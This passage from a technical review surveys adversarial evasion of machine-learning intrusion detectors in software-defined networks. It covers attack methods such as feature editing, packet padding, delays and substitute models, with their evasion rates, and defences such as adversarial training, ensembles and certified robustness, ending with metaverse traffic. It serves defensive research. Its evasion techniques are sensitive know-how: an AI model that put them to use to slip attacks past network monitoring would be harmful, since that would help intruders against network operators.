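The tree has two main branches, editing the features and changing packets. To edit the features, an attacker has to reach them inside the detector, which an outsider normally cannot do. Changing packets avoids this problem, but the attacker has to satisfy much the same conditions as in Pierazzi and colleagues' framework. To plan the changes, the attacker also needs to know which features the detector uses and how it processes them. The attacker cannot learn this by querying the detector, because its output goes to the network's administrators.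 elShehaby and Matrawy argue that if an attacker had enough control of the detector to read its output, the problem would no longer be one of machine learning.

They identify three routes that might work, each with a catch:

- **Blind changes.** Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, with no knowledge of the detector. This is easy, but it can make an attack more visible. Ganesan and Sarac's results show the same risk, since padding a slow flood made three models detect it again.
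- **Side channels.** Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred a detector's behaviour from response times, dropped packets and processor use. These signals also change with ordinary network load, and collecting them takes time. An outsider would rarely be able to see the processor use at all.
- **A substitute model.** Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained their own detector and attacked that. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training dataset, which a real attacker would not have.

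This argument is strong against attacks that compute a precise change from a model's gradients. It is weaker if the SDN blocks traffic automatically, because a compromised host gets some feedback when it is blocked.

The argument does not rule out simple attacks, and elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes the most practical kind of attack. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's altered flood, which predates the period the review covers, was close to this kind. A slower flood may well get through even if evasion by exact calculation is impractical.

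### Does retraining weaken an attack?

elShehaby and Matrawy add that most experiments attack a model that never changes, whereas an operator may retrain a detector regularly. An attacker who studies the model on Monday may face a different one on Tuesday.

The experiment used three days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset not recorded on an SDN. The detectors were a neural network with 50 input features, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. Each day, the models were retrained on a random sample from all the days so far, so that they would still detect older attacks. The training data contained no adversarial examples.

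The attacker had full access to the first day's models and edited features directly, rather than packets, using the fast gradient method, PGD and a close relative of PGD. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately chose this unrealistically strong attacker, reasoning that if simple retraining hampers it, retraining should also hamper a weaker one. They then used the first day's gradients to attack the models from all three days.

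The table converts their recall figures into evasion rates, in per cent. Before the attacks, all three models caught virtually every malicious flow.

| Model | Attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Fast gradient | 48.7 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Neural network | PGD | 49.9 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| Convolutional network | Fast gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
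| Support vector machine | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

(The 10.4% for the fast gradient method after two days does not agree with the accuracy and F1 score in the same row of the paper, which imply about 6%.)

Retraining clearly helped the neural network. The attack lost about three quarters of its effect in one day, although PGD did slightly better on the second day than on the first.

The convolutional network's results provide little evidence about evasion, because the model missed few attacks to begin with. PGD cut its accuracy to 58.4%, but mainly by causing false alarms. The figures imply that the model flagged about 75% of benign flows. The experiment altered those flows as well as the malicious ones, although an attacker who only wants to hide an attack has no reason to alter other people's traffic.

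Surprisingly, after retraining, the support vector machine went from missing every malicious flow to missing none, and all its scores returned exactly to their values before the attack. In a linear model, changes made to fool the old version have no effect on the new score only if they happen to cancel out under the new weights. Since the retrained model learned partly from the same data, some of the old attack's effect should have remained. The paper attributes the general improvement to a shift in the decision boundary, but such a complete recovery could also be due to an error in the test.

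The experiment shows that gradients computed before retraining become less useful to an attacker afterward. The attacker never got to study the retrained models, so the experiment does not show whether they were harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to make little difference against blind changes, which use no gradients.

Daily retraining also requires correct labels. The dataset came with them, but on a running network someone would have to label each day's traffic before the next model could learn from it. If the detector labeled the traffic itself, any attack that evaded it would enter the training data as benign.

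### An attack designed for an outsider

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, try to answer the practical objections with an attack that uses neither gradients nor feedback from the target. The attacker is an outsider who trains a substitute model and directly changes only a flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Features that depend on these, such as packets per second, change with them. The protocol, the ports and everything the victim sends back stay the same.

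The method moves a malicious flow gradually towards the average benign one. If *x* is the original value of a feature and *b* is its benign average, the value at step *t* is, according to the paper's algorithm:

*x*′ = *x* + *c* · *t* · (*b* − *x*)

The constant *c* sets the size of the steps. Suppose a flow lasts 0.5 seconds, the benign average is 10.5 seconds and *c* is 0.01. The first step adds 0.1 seconds, and the tenth and last step adds 1 second. At every step, the program corrects values outside the valid range and tries all seven combinations of the three features. It stops when the substitute model labels the flow benign.

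Debicha and colleagues tested this on two datasets of attacks on connected devices, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT. For DDoS attacks, the detection rate of XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor attacks, detection fell from over 90% to under 10% with every model they tried. Overall, the four target models still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered attacks, averaged over four kinds of substitute model.

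Although the paper describes how an attacker could delay or pad packets, the experiment appears to have altered only records. The attacker also had better data than an outsider would. In the threat model, the attacker builds a copy of the target's network and records traffic there, but Debicha and colleagues instead split each dataset equally between the attacker and the defender. The halves contain different records from the same machines and attack tools. This is close to the assumption that elShehaby and Matrawy criticised in the 2023 attack, and it probably makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice.

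Altering the traffic seems to hinder the attacker only slightly, but Debicha and colleagues did not measure the effect fully. The average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds, and computing an altered flow took less than two seconds. Whether an extra second matters depends on the attack. Stretching a half-second burst to 1.5 seconds cuts its packet rate by two thirds, and they did not test how much harm the slower attack would do.

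They conclude that duration is especially important for evasion, since changing it alone was often enough. The order of the search may partly explain this. At each step the program tries duration first and stops at the first success, so it never tests whether changing the packet or byte count would have worked equally well.

Neither paper tests retraining against Debicha and colleagues' attack, but it might help less there than against the gradient attacks in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment. A gradient attack exploits a weakness in one particular model, and retraining can move that weakness. Debicha and colleagues' attack makes a flow more like average benign traffic, which changes less when a model is retrained.

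### What happens when the attacker has to send packets?

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) comes closer to a running network, although it is designed to evade a different kind of classifier, one that censors use to block certain applications. The classifier examines up to the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. NetGuise disguises a blocked application as a particular allowed one by padding and delaying packets. It cannot remove, split, reorder or shrink them.

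NetGuise needs a cooperating program at each end of the connection, because each end can alter only the packets it sends. Malware that communicates with its operator's server could meet this condition, but someone flooding or breaking into a victim's server could not, because the victim's server would have to run one of the programs.

The attacker trains NetGuise on a substitute classifier and gets no feedback from the real one. Wu and colleagues then tested two situations. In one, NetGuise could see all 30 packets before altering any of them. In the other, it had to alter and release each packet without knowing what would come next. The table shows success rates in per cent on two datasets, one of encrypted VPN traffic and one of mobile applications:

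| Traffic | Result | All 30 packets visible | Packet by packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Labelled as the chosen application | 82.0 | 33.2 |
| VPN | Given any wrong label | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| Mobile | Labelled as the chosen application | 81.8 | 5.6 |
| Mobile | Given any wrong label | 89.7 | 41.9 |

The packet-by-packet figures are averages over classifiers that decide after 5 to 30 packets, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. But even at the packet count where it did best on VPN traffic, NetGuise reached only 37.9% when working packet by packet.

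An attacker can evade an intrusion detector with any benign label, so the relevant rate probably lies between the "chosen application" and "any wrong label" rows. The first column is closer to a scripted attack, where the attacker may be able to plan most of the outgoing packets in advance. The second is more realistic for an interactive session, where each packet depends on the last reply. Most experiments on flow statistics assume the attacker knows even more than in the first column, because they alter a record after the whole flow has finished.

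Wu and colleagues replayed 200 altered VPN flows through a Mininet network with a Ryu controller and an OpenFlow switch, captured them at the switch and classified them. Of the altered flows, 80.1% were classified as the application they were meant to imitate, compared with 3.2% of unaltered flows. The success rate was only a few percentage points lower than before the replay. It fell about twice as much for flows that relied on precise delays as for those that relied on padding, because the network added roughly 2 milliseconds of random variation to packet timing.

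This is good evidence that the altered packets are valid and that their disguise still works after they cross a small SDN. However, a replay sends stored packets on a schedule, without two programs reacting to each other. The high success rate also suggests that NetGuise had access to all 30 packets when it altered these flows, so the 80.1% should not be taken as the success rate of a live attack.

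The disguise uses extra bandwidth and slows traffic. With all the packets visible, NetGuise added 26% more bytes and 38% more delay on average. Working packet by packet on VPN traffic, it added only 3% more bytes but almost 50% more delay, the most the experiment allowed. In a separate test on a 50-megabit link, the network lost no packets until the padding pushed demand above the link's capacity. The overhead might be acceptable for malware that sends short messages, but less so for someone copying a large database.

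Unlike Debicha and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no data from the target's network. They trained NetGuise on either video or VPN traffic and used it against a classifier of mobile traffic. Even with all the packets visible, it imitated the chosen application in only 42% to 49% of cases, compared with an average of about 82% when trained on mobile traffic. Success rates from experiments that split one dataset between attacker and defender may be too high by a similar margin.

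Retraining also helped in this experiment, but much less than in elShehaby and Matrawy's. In each round, the classifier learned from the latest disguised traffic, and the attacker trained a new version of NetGuise in response. Over four rounds, the attack's success rate on VPN traffic fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and finally 43.5%. The shrinking gains suggest that retraining is much less effective when the attacker can also adapt.

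Having the classifier wait for more packets before deciding was more effective. NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets, and its success rate fell to 43.6% when the classifier read 50 packets and to 26.1% when it read 100. An attacker could respond by altering more packets, but this would add overhead. Waiting could help against malware that keeps a connection open, but it would do little against floods of very short flows, like those Pekar and Jozsa studied.

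## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

Adversarial training retrains a detector on both ordinary traffic and correctly labelled altered attacks, so that it learns to recognise such attacks. Other defences combine the votes of several models, check for signs that someone has altered the traffic, or prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the detector's classification. Most of them work well against the alterations they were designed for, but few experiments test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

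### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss on the training records as small as possible. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss as small as possible. In the notation used earlier, the version that Abusnaina and colleagues give is:

minimise over θ: E[ max over *d* ∈ *S* of *J*(*x* + *d*, *y*; θ) ]

E is the average over training records, and *S* is the set of changes the defender expects an attacker to make. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's response. Training software approximates the inner maximum by running an attack such as PGD on the current model.

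The linear detector from earlier gave a flood a score of 1.7, and changing each feature by 0.3 reduced the score to −0.4. If *S* allows changes of up to 0.3 to each feature, −0.4 is the worst case, and the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.91. A second detector uses only packet rate, with *s* = 4*r* − 1.5. It also gives this flood a score of 1.7, but its worst case is 1.7 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.5, with a loss of 0.47. On this record, adversarial training would favour the second detector.

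An attacker could still fool that detector by lowering the packet rate by 0.45, because this change is outside *S* and training did not cover it. Choosing *S* is a particular problem for network traffic, because the small, independent changes common in image research include many impossible records and leave out large changes that an attacker could easily make. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020), which altered live packet timings and sizes to defeat traffic classifiers, found that defences adapted from image recognition were ineffective because they ignored the constraints on traffic features.

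### Flow-Merge after adversarial training

Abusnaina and colleagues retrained their detector on examples from Flow-Merge, which blends a record with a "mask" from another class. They then tested it on examples made with the same masks or with different masks from the same class. The table gives the share of examples detected, in per cent:

| Training and test examples | Known masks | Unknown masks |
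|---|---|---|
| One class, tested on the same class | 61.83–98.01 | 39.38–95.07 |
| One class, tested on the other classes | 15.05–45.18 | 18.89–29.20 |
| All eight classes | 63.01 | 49.31 |

The detector mostly learned to recognise the particular blends it had seen. In the test on all classes, its performance fell by almost 14 percentage points even when the new mask came from a familiar class. An attacker only needs to record different benign traffic to change masks.

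Training on all eight classes gave a lower score than almost every test on a single class. This may be partly because Flow-Merge is symmetric, so two identical merged records can have opposite labels, depending on which traffic served as the mask. If the training set contained both, the detector was trained on contradictory labels. A defender could avoid this by labelling any record that contains an attack as malicious, so the 63.01% may underestimate what adversarial training can do.

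Abusnaina and colleagues also do not report accuracy on unaltered traffic after retraining, so it is unclear whether the defence reduces it. They conclude that adversarial training works against the generic image attacks, but they report results only for Flow-Merge.

### GADoT: borrowing values from benign traffic

GADoT, the work of Abdelaty and colleagues, comes closer to the changes a real attacker would make. It protects LUCID, a convolutional network that reads 11 header fields from up to 10 packets of a flow within a 10-second window. Shorter flows have empty rows filled with zeros. The training works as follows:

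1. A Wasserstein GAN learns from benign traffic only, until its generator produces realistic benign records.
2. For each header field in turn, the program copies the attack records and replaces that field with values from generated benign records.
3. For a twelfth feature, the number of packets in the flow, it fills the empty rows with generated packets.
4. LUCID trains on the original records and all the altered copies, with every attack still labelled as an attack.

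The generator never uses LUCID to create adversarial examples. Abdelaty and colleagues kept the two separate because a model that helps create its own adversarial examples can learn to produce weak ones instead of learning to resist strong ones.

They trained one model on 52,698 records of SYN floods and normal traffic, and another on 265,902 records that included web floods, which overwhelm a server with page requests. For the tests, they altered packets and let LUCID compute the features, so these are traffic-space results. They also compared GADoT with two simpler kinds of adversarial training, one that borrowed values from real benign records and one that used the fast gradient method. The table shows evasion rates in per cent:

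| Altered attack | No defence | GADoT | Real benign values | Fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood, fragmentation flag varied | 50.7 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| SYN flood, dummy packets added | 34.9 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 14.9 |
| SYN flood, SYN packets repeated | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SYN flood, flag, payload and dummy packets | 58.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 56.6 |
| SYN flood, flag, payload and repeated SYNs | 53.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
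| Web flood, random delays | 61.5 | 1.8 | 16.6 | 31.2 |
| Web flood, fragmented packets | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 20.2 |

GADoT trained the detector on floods with one altered feature at a time, but the detector also resisted floods with three alterations. This is good evidence that it learned more than the specific alterations it saw in training. Fast gradient training did much worse and doubled the evasion rate of the fragmented web flood.

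The first row probably understates the original weakness. The alteration randomly set a single bit to 0 or 1, which tells routers whether they may split a packet. An evasion rate of almost exactly half suggests that the detector missed nearly every flow with one of the two values. An attacker who always chose that value might have evaded detection almost every time. As with time-to-live in InSDN, the detector seems to have relied on a trait of the tool that generated its training attacks.

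On unaltered SYN floods, GADoT kept recall at 100% but lowered precision from 99.85% to 97.39%. Abdelaty and colleagues describe the overall loss as less than 1.5% of the F1 score, but false alarms rose from about 1.5 to about 27 for every 1,000 attacks detected. If the test had equal numbers of benign and malicious records, as the training set did, the false positive rate rose from about 0.15% to 2.7%. The web-flood model's precision rose slightly, and its recall fell by only 0.12 points.

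GADoT adds no computation when the detector runs, since the neural network's size and structure stay the same. It does add computation during training, because each attack record may have a dozen altered copies.

Abdelaty and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the common traffic features but has no access to the model. They used the same alterations before and after the defence, and did not search for new ones that would fool the retrained detector. The near-zero rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not adapt.

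More recent work supports adversarial training. *RepTC* (2026), which develops small traffic classifiers for connected devices, inserted extra bytes at packet boundaries and found that models trained only on clean traffic had limited resistance. Training on padded traffic made the models substantially more robust, but the test again used the kind of attack they had been trained on.

### Making several models agree

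An attacker who can fool one model may not be able to fool three at once. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras present a set of attacks and defences called TIKI-TAKA in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. They trained three kinds of neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and counted a flow as benign only if all three networks labelled it benign.

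Zhang and colleagues tested the ensemble with five black-box attacks that learn from repeated queries. The attacks could change 22 features, mostly the timing of packets, by up to 20% each. The researchers rejected records that broke simple rules, such as those with a mean above the maximum. The attacks evaded single networks in up to 35.7% of cases. When the researchers reran them with the ensemble as the target, the attacks succeeded in 8.0% to 13.9% of cases if the detector only separated attacks from benign traffic, and in 10.0% to 15.0% if it also named the type of attack. This is a more demanding test than GADoT's, because the attacks could adjust to the defence.

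The three networks share weaknesses. Among the detectors that identified attack types, 90% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another with a quite different structure. More altered flows therefore get past all three networks than the 2.7% that would if each missed 30% and their mistakes were independent.

Results also differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The ensemble stopped almost every altered botnet flow, but one query method still disguised 68% of the flows from one type of web flood. The ensemble that names attack types labelled 88% of infiltration flows benign even before they were altered.

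On unaltered traffic, the ensemble that only separated attacks from benign traffic had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 95.4%, which Zhang and colleagues consider very close to the performance of its members. Given the share of attacks in the data, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. Requiring all the networks to agree that a flow is benign tends to add false alarms, because any one of them can raise an alarm. The ensemble also has to run three models on every flow.

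Voting is much less useful under a looser rule. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, built ensembles from strong individual models, but a majority vote let 60% of adversarial examples through, no better than the average single model. Under a majority rule, the attacker can ignore the models that are hardest to fool. The voting rule seems to be an important part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the two experiments used different attacks and data. Alatawi also cites two earlier studies that disagree about whether ensembles help.

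### Detecting the attacker's queries

TIKI-TAKA's other defences are a form of adversarial training and a query detector. For the training, Zhang and colleagues attacked all their networks with three versions of the fast gradient method, using 250,000 malicious flows, and produced about 3.45 million successful adversarial examples. They then retrained the networks on the enlarged dataset. They used these white-box examples to prepare the networks for black-box attacks, assuming that different methods exploit similar weaknesses. According to the paper's abstract, the defences restored detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic.

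Query detection tries to catch attackers while they are still searching for an adversarial example. An attacker who adjusts a flow little by little sends many nearly identical flows. An encoder measures how similar incoming flows are, so that the system can blacklist the sender before one of the variations works. The attack that needed the fewest queries against the ensemble used roughly 200, and the others needed thousands or more, which gives the defender many similar flows to detect.

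Query detection may be less useful in an SDN than one would expect. Automatic blocking already ends a query attack from any one address, and a detector that only alerts an administrator gives the attacker no feedback. Query detection is most useful when the network drops a malicious flow but continues to accept traffic from its sender. Attackers would be harder to recognise if they spread queries over many machines, and they need no queries if they train a substitute model.

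### Giving altered traffic its own label

Alatawi's main proposal, AR-NIDS, uses a detector to classify traffic as normal, an ordinary attack or an adversarially altered attack, and a second model to identify the algorithm that altered it. Alatawi used 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several public datasets. Alatawi ran eight attacks on a neural network and tested whether the resulting examples also fooled 14 other kinds of model.

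The attacks' average success rate fell from 56% without a defence to 25% with adversarial training alone, and to 3% with an ensemble trained on adversarial examples. (The abstract gives the undefended rate as 41%, but the paper's recall figures support 56%.) Adversarial training alone cut PGD's success rate to 5% and the fast gradient method's to 3%, but 39% of examples from one version of Carlini-Wagner still evaded it, compared with 9% for an ensemble without adversarial training. The adversarially trained ensemble completely stopped every attack except ZOO, which still succeeded 27% of the time.

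The fall from 56% to 3% makes the defence look better than it is, because it compares an average of 15 models with an ensemble built from the strongest one, LightGBM. The starting rate for LightGBM alone can be worked out from its recall, which was 98% on the 230,879 unaltered attacks and 87% when 205,224 altered ones joined them:

(0.87 × 436,103 − 0.98 × 230,879) / 205,224 ≈ 75%

Undefended LightGBM therefore already caught about three quarters of the altered attacks. In a like-for-like comparison, the defence cut evasion from about 25% to 3%, which is still a large improvement.

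A more serious limitation is that the training and test examples came from the same eight algorithms, aimed at the same network. The second model identified the responsible algorithm with 97% accuracy and recognised four of the eight almost perfectly, so each algorithm evidently leaves a recognisable pattern in the records. The detector may have learned those patterns, some of which could be combinations of values that no real traffic has. An attacker who sends real packets would not produce those combinations, and one who uses a different algorithm might leave different patterns. Alatawi acknowledges that the experiment covers features rather than packets and does not test unseen methods.

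The 3% figure is therefore good evidence that a detector can recognise the output of known software, but weak evidence that it can recognise traffic from a person who pads or delays packets by hand.

### RAIDS: checking whether a record can be rebuilt

Sarıkaya's RAIDS looks for signs that a record does not fit normal patterns. It has three main parts:

1. An autoencoder rebuilds each traffic record. For a record *x* and its rebuilt version *x̂*, the difference, or reconstruction error, can be written as ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².
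2. A classifier uses this error as an input, so a person does not have to choose a single threshold above which every record counts as an attack.
3. Several sets of features make it harder for the attacker to guess what the detector measures.

The earlier padding example shows why this could work. If someone edits only the mean packet size, an autoencoder that has learned how the mean relates to the byte total will tend to rebuild a mean that fits the total, so the edited value produces a large error. An attacker who pads the packets themselves changes all the related features together and may leave no such inconsistency.

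An autoencoder that learns to rebuild benign traffic too well may also rebuild malicious traffic it has never seen, so its reconstruction error no longer separates the two (*Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2020). Flatscher, Stojanovic and Özdenizci studied attacks on an autoencoder-based detector for a water distribution system, where small changes can disguise an attack as normal behaviour. Their defences aimed to increase the smallest change an attacker would need. Chung and Han's attack also produced lower reconstruction errors than ordinary attacks.

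Success on Sarıkaya's GAN data would show that RAIDS can resist that generator, but not an attacker who trains a new one to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. Using several feature sets protects RAIDS only as long as the attacker does not know them. An attacker who knew them could include them all in the search, although evading detection on every set at once should still be harder than on one.

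### Proving that small changes cannot work

The defences so far have been tested only by experiment, so a better attack could defeat them. Certified robustness instead gives a mathematical guarantee for a particular flow. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the flow, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent label. If a large majority of copies get the same label, a small change to the original flow cannot change which label is most frequent.

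In the simplest version, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability *p*, it cannot change as long as the straight-line length of the attacker's change is less than:

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the noise on the gaps between packets has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "malicious". Then *R* = 50 × 1.28 = 64 milliseconds. The attacker could add just under 64 milliseconds to one gap, or just under 16 milliseconds to each of 16 gaps, without changing the label. Software has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

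This version does not cover an attacker who inserts packets, because insertion changes the length of the sequence as well as its values. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed noise that covers any combination of padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy packets. They tested it on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets against three kinds of attack that combine such changes, and report significantly stronger guarantees than earlier methods. The method works with different model structures and flow representations. The accompanying code, *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), includes both datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23.

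The guarantee is the only one of these defences that holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model. However, it covers only the three listed changes, up to a certain size, so it does not cover an edited time-to-live value, for example. Large delays can also fall outside it. The largest average change in duration in Debicha and colleagues' experiment was about 1.2 seconds. Spread evenly over 16 gaps, a delay of 1.2 seconds has a straight-line length of 300 milliseconds, more than four times the limit in the example above. The guarantee also protects whatever label the model chose, so an attack that the model already labels benign can have a certificate.

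More noise allows a larger *R* but makes it harder for the model to tell flows apart, which can lower accuracy on ordinary traffic. Smoothing also requires more computation. A detector that classifies 1,000 noisy copies of each flow does about 1,000 times as much work as one without smoothing. That might be acceptable on a separate server that examines a few suspicious flows, but probably not inside a switch.

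### How the defences compare

| Defence | Attacks tested | Effect on clean traffic | Running cost | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Flow-Merge examples | Merged records | Not reported | No change | New masks cut detection from 63% to 49% |
| GADoT | Six altered SYN floods and two altered web floods, as packets | More false alarms on SYN floods; almost no loss on web floods | No change | Not tested |
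| TIKI-TAKA's unanimous vote | Five query attacks on records | Close to the single models | Three models per flow | 8% to 15% evasion when the attacks query the ensemble |
| AR-NIDS | Eight attacks on records | 98% balanced accuracy, with altered attacks included | An ensemble, plus a second model for suspected alterations | Not tested |
| RAIDS | Records from GANs | No figure in the abstract | An autoencoder and classifier, with several feature sets | Depends partly on keeping the feature sets secret |
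| CertTA | Padding, delays and dummy packets | Depends on the amount of noise | Many classifications per flow | Guaranteed up to a certain size of change |

The evasion rates are not a fair way to rank the defences, because the attacks differ so much. An evasion rate of 8% against an attacker who can query the ensemble thousands of times may be a better result than 0% against a fixed set of altered floods. GADoT provides the most relevant evidence for the flood that Aiken and Scott-Hayward disguised, because Abdelaty and colleagues altered real packets, including their payloads and timing.

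A defence could combine GADoT with the unanimous vote by using three adversarially trained models and letting a flow pass only if all three agree that it is benign. However, the models' false alarms could add up. At the 2.7% rate estimated for GADoT's SYN-flood model, one model alone would raise 27,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day.

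## What do these attacks mean for networks that carry metaverse traffic?

An attack that evades an SDN's detector could disrupt any service on the network. Some researchers raise this concern about the metaverse, where many people share a virtual space and their devices constantly exchange movement data, sound and pictures. The concern is reasonable, but the experiments behind it used other kinds of traffic.

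### Which services still run

*Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (Dey, Barradas and Hakak, 2026) defines the metaverse as a three-dimensional online environment in which people interact through avatars. Its examples include games such as Roblox and Fortnite, social platforms such as VRChat, and virtual offices. *Metaverse-IDS* (Gaber, Awotunde and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more broadly, to include smartwatches, household appliances and other connected devices that interact with a virtual world. This broader meaning lets researchers treat recordings of ordinary connected devices as metaverse data.

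Several metaverse services closed or shrank in 2026. *元宇宙之死* ("The Death of the Metaverse") (无梦生, 2026) reports that the social game platform Rec Room closed on 1 June because it cost more to run than it earned, though it still had millions of monthly users when it announced the closure in March. The Japanese virtual world Holoearth closed on 28 June, and Spatial stopped hosting ordinary creators' worlds on 27 July. ENGAGE XR, which provides virtual spaces for meetings and training, had not announced a closing date by September, but its board was preparing to liquidate the company.

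Meta's Horizon Worlds was still running in November, in a reduced form. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports that Meta decided in March to drop it from headsets, but days later chose to keep headset support for the older worlds. Most of the rest is moving to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing mobile games. A phone game doesn't have to send head or hand movements, so its traffic may look quite different from a headset's.

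### What the traffic looks like

*Immersive Multimedia Communication* (2025) surveys streaming for extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. It divides a session into two stages. The device first connects and loads the virtual world, then exchanges data over UDP at regular intervals. The upload carries the user's actions, synchronisation messages and reports on which video frames arrived. The download is mostly video frames, each sent as a large burst of packets.

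Some services have the headset draw the scene instead of sending it video, and VRChat seems to be one of them. *Experimental Studies of Metaverse Streaming* (2024) recorded a user downloading an average of 8.9 megabits per second (Mbps) while connecting, with a peak of 74.5 Mbps. Once connected and alone in the virtual world, the user downloaded 0.002 Mbps. This rate grew almost linearly as three other people joined. *Will Metaverse be NextG Internet?* (2022) found similar growth in Meta's virtual office, Horizon Workrooms.

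Other papers estimate the data rates that such services need and the delays they can tolerate. *Bidirectional Age of Incorrect Information* (2025) covers social virtual reality, and *Generative-AI for XR Content Transmission in the Metaverse* (2026) covers two more demanding uses: volumetric video, which viewers can see from any angle, and touch feedback, for example in remote surgery.

| Service or use | Kind of figure | Data rate per user (Mbps) | Delay |
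|---|---|---|---|
| VRChat, one user alone | Measured | 0.03 up, 0.002 down | 104–111 ms |
| Horizon Workrooms, two users | Measured | About 0.6 up, 2–3 down | – |
| Social virtual reality | Stated need | 10–100 | Below 30–50 ms |
| Volumetric video | Stated need | Up to 2,900 | – |
| Touch feedback | Stated need | – | 1 ms round trip |

The measured services used much less data than the stated requirements, and people held a conversation in VRChat with about twice the supposed maximum delay. The delay limits are therefore better read as targets for a good experience than as points where a service stops working.

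Movement data use little bandwidth but many packets. *Bidirectional Age of Incorrect Information* puts an avatar update at 100 to 500 bytes, sent 30 to 90 times a second. That comes to 0.024 to 0.36 Mbps. VRChat's measured upload was near the bottom of this range.

*MuMeNet* (2025), which presents a simulator for musical performances in the metaverse, expects future networks to carry this traffic in slices. A network slice is a virtual part of a 5G or 6G network reserved for one kind of service. The three common kinds are a broadband slice for high data rates, a low-delay slice for urgent messages that must arrive reliably, and a device slice for large numbers of simple sensors. Video would suit the broadband slice, and touch feedback the low-delay slice. An SDN controller could install the forwarding rules for each slice. This is still largely a plan, since *MuMeNet* reports that metaverse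 slices have no standard design and that researchers lack testbeds for them.

### How a flood on a test network became a metaverse risk

Qayyum, Butt and colleagues connect SDN evasion to the metaverse in their 2022 survey, *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses*. They expect metaverse services to reach huge numbers of users over wireless networks that rely on machine learning for tasks such as analysing traffic and managing load. They reason that the metaverse will probably be vulnerable because attackers can fool machine learning.

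As evidence of the risk to the metaverse, Qayyum and colleagues list nine attacks on networking applications, including Aiken and Scott-Hayward's disguised flood against the Neptune detector. The other eight include attacks on models that classify Tor traffic, recognise radio signals and spot faults in a mobile network. None of the datasets named in the list contains metaverse traffic. The list is good evidence that attackers can fool many kinds of network model, but Qayyum and colleagues infer the risk to the metaverse from it and do not measure that risk directly.

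The inference also depends on which detectors operators use. A metaverse network whose detector relied on simple traffic totals, as Neptune did, would probably have the same weakness, because a SYN flood works the same way against a virtual world's login server as against a shop's web server. The survey's discussion of networking does not identify any metaverse operator that uses such a detector.

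### Detectors proposed for the metaverse

In *MetaWatch*, Nkoro, Njoku and colleagues (2025) review 14 studies from 2021 to 2024 on network intrusion detection for the metaverse. They conclude that the datasets used to train the detectors miss the main features of metaverse traffic. They know of one public recording of actual metaverse traffic, from platforms such as Roblox and Zepeto, but it contains no attacks.

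The table shows one detector from the survey that was trained on SDN traffic, along with Metaverse-IDS and a newer system called AME-GAN. Xu and Cao (2025) developed AME-GAN in *Adaptive Multiobjective Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Network for Metaverse Network Intrusion Detection*.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy | Evasion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | InSDN | 99.8% | None reported |
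| Metaverse-IDS | BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT | 99.8% | None reported |
| AME-GAN | NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 | 79.17%, 77.97%, 99.75% | None reported |

Ding and colleagues' detector has the closest connection to SDNs, but the InSDN dataset contains no traffic from virtual worlds. Some of the dataset's attacks are also very easy to separate from its normal traffic, so the 99.8% score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a network of headsets.

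Metaverse-IDS condenses a record's features into a smaller set of numbers, then classifies them with a convolutional neural network. Nkoro and colleagues criticise it for using data that do not reflect metaverse networks and for including no defence against adversarial attacks. Attackers may be able to evade it, since Debicha and colleagues' altered flows often evaded other models trained on the same two datasets, though Metaverse-IDS might be easier or harder to evade than those models.

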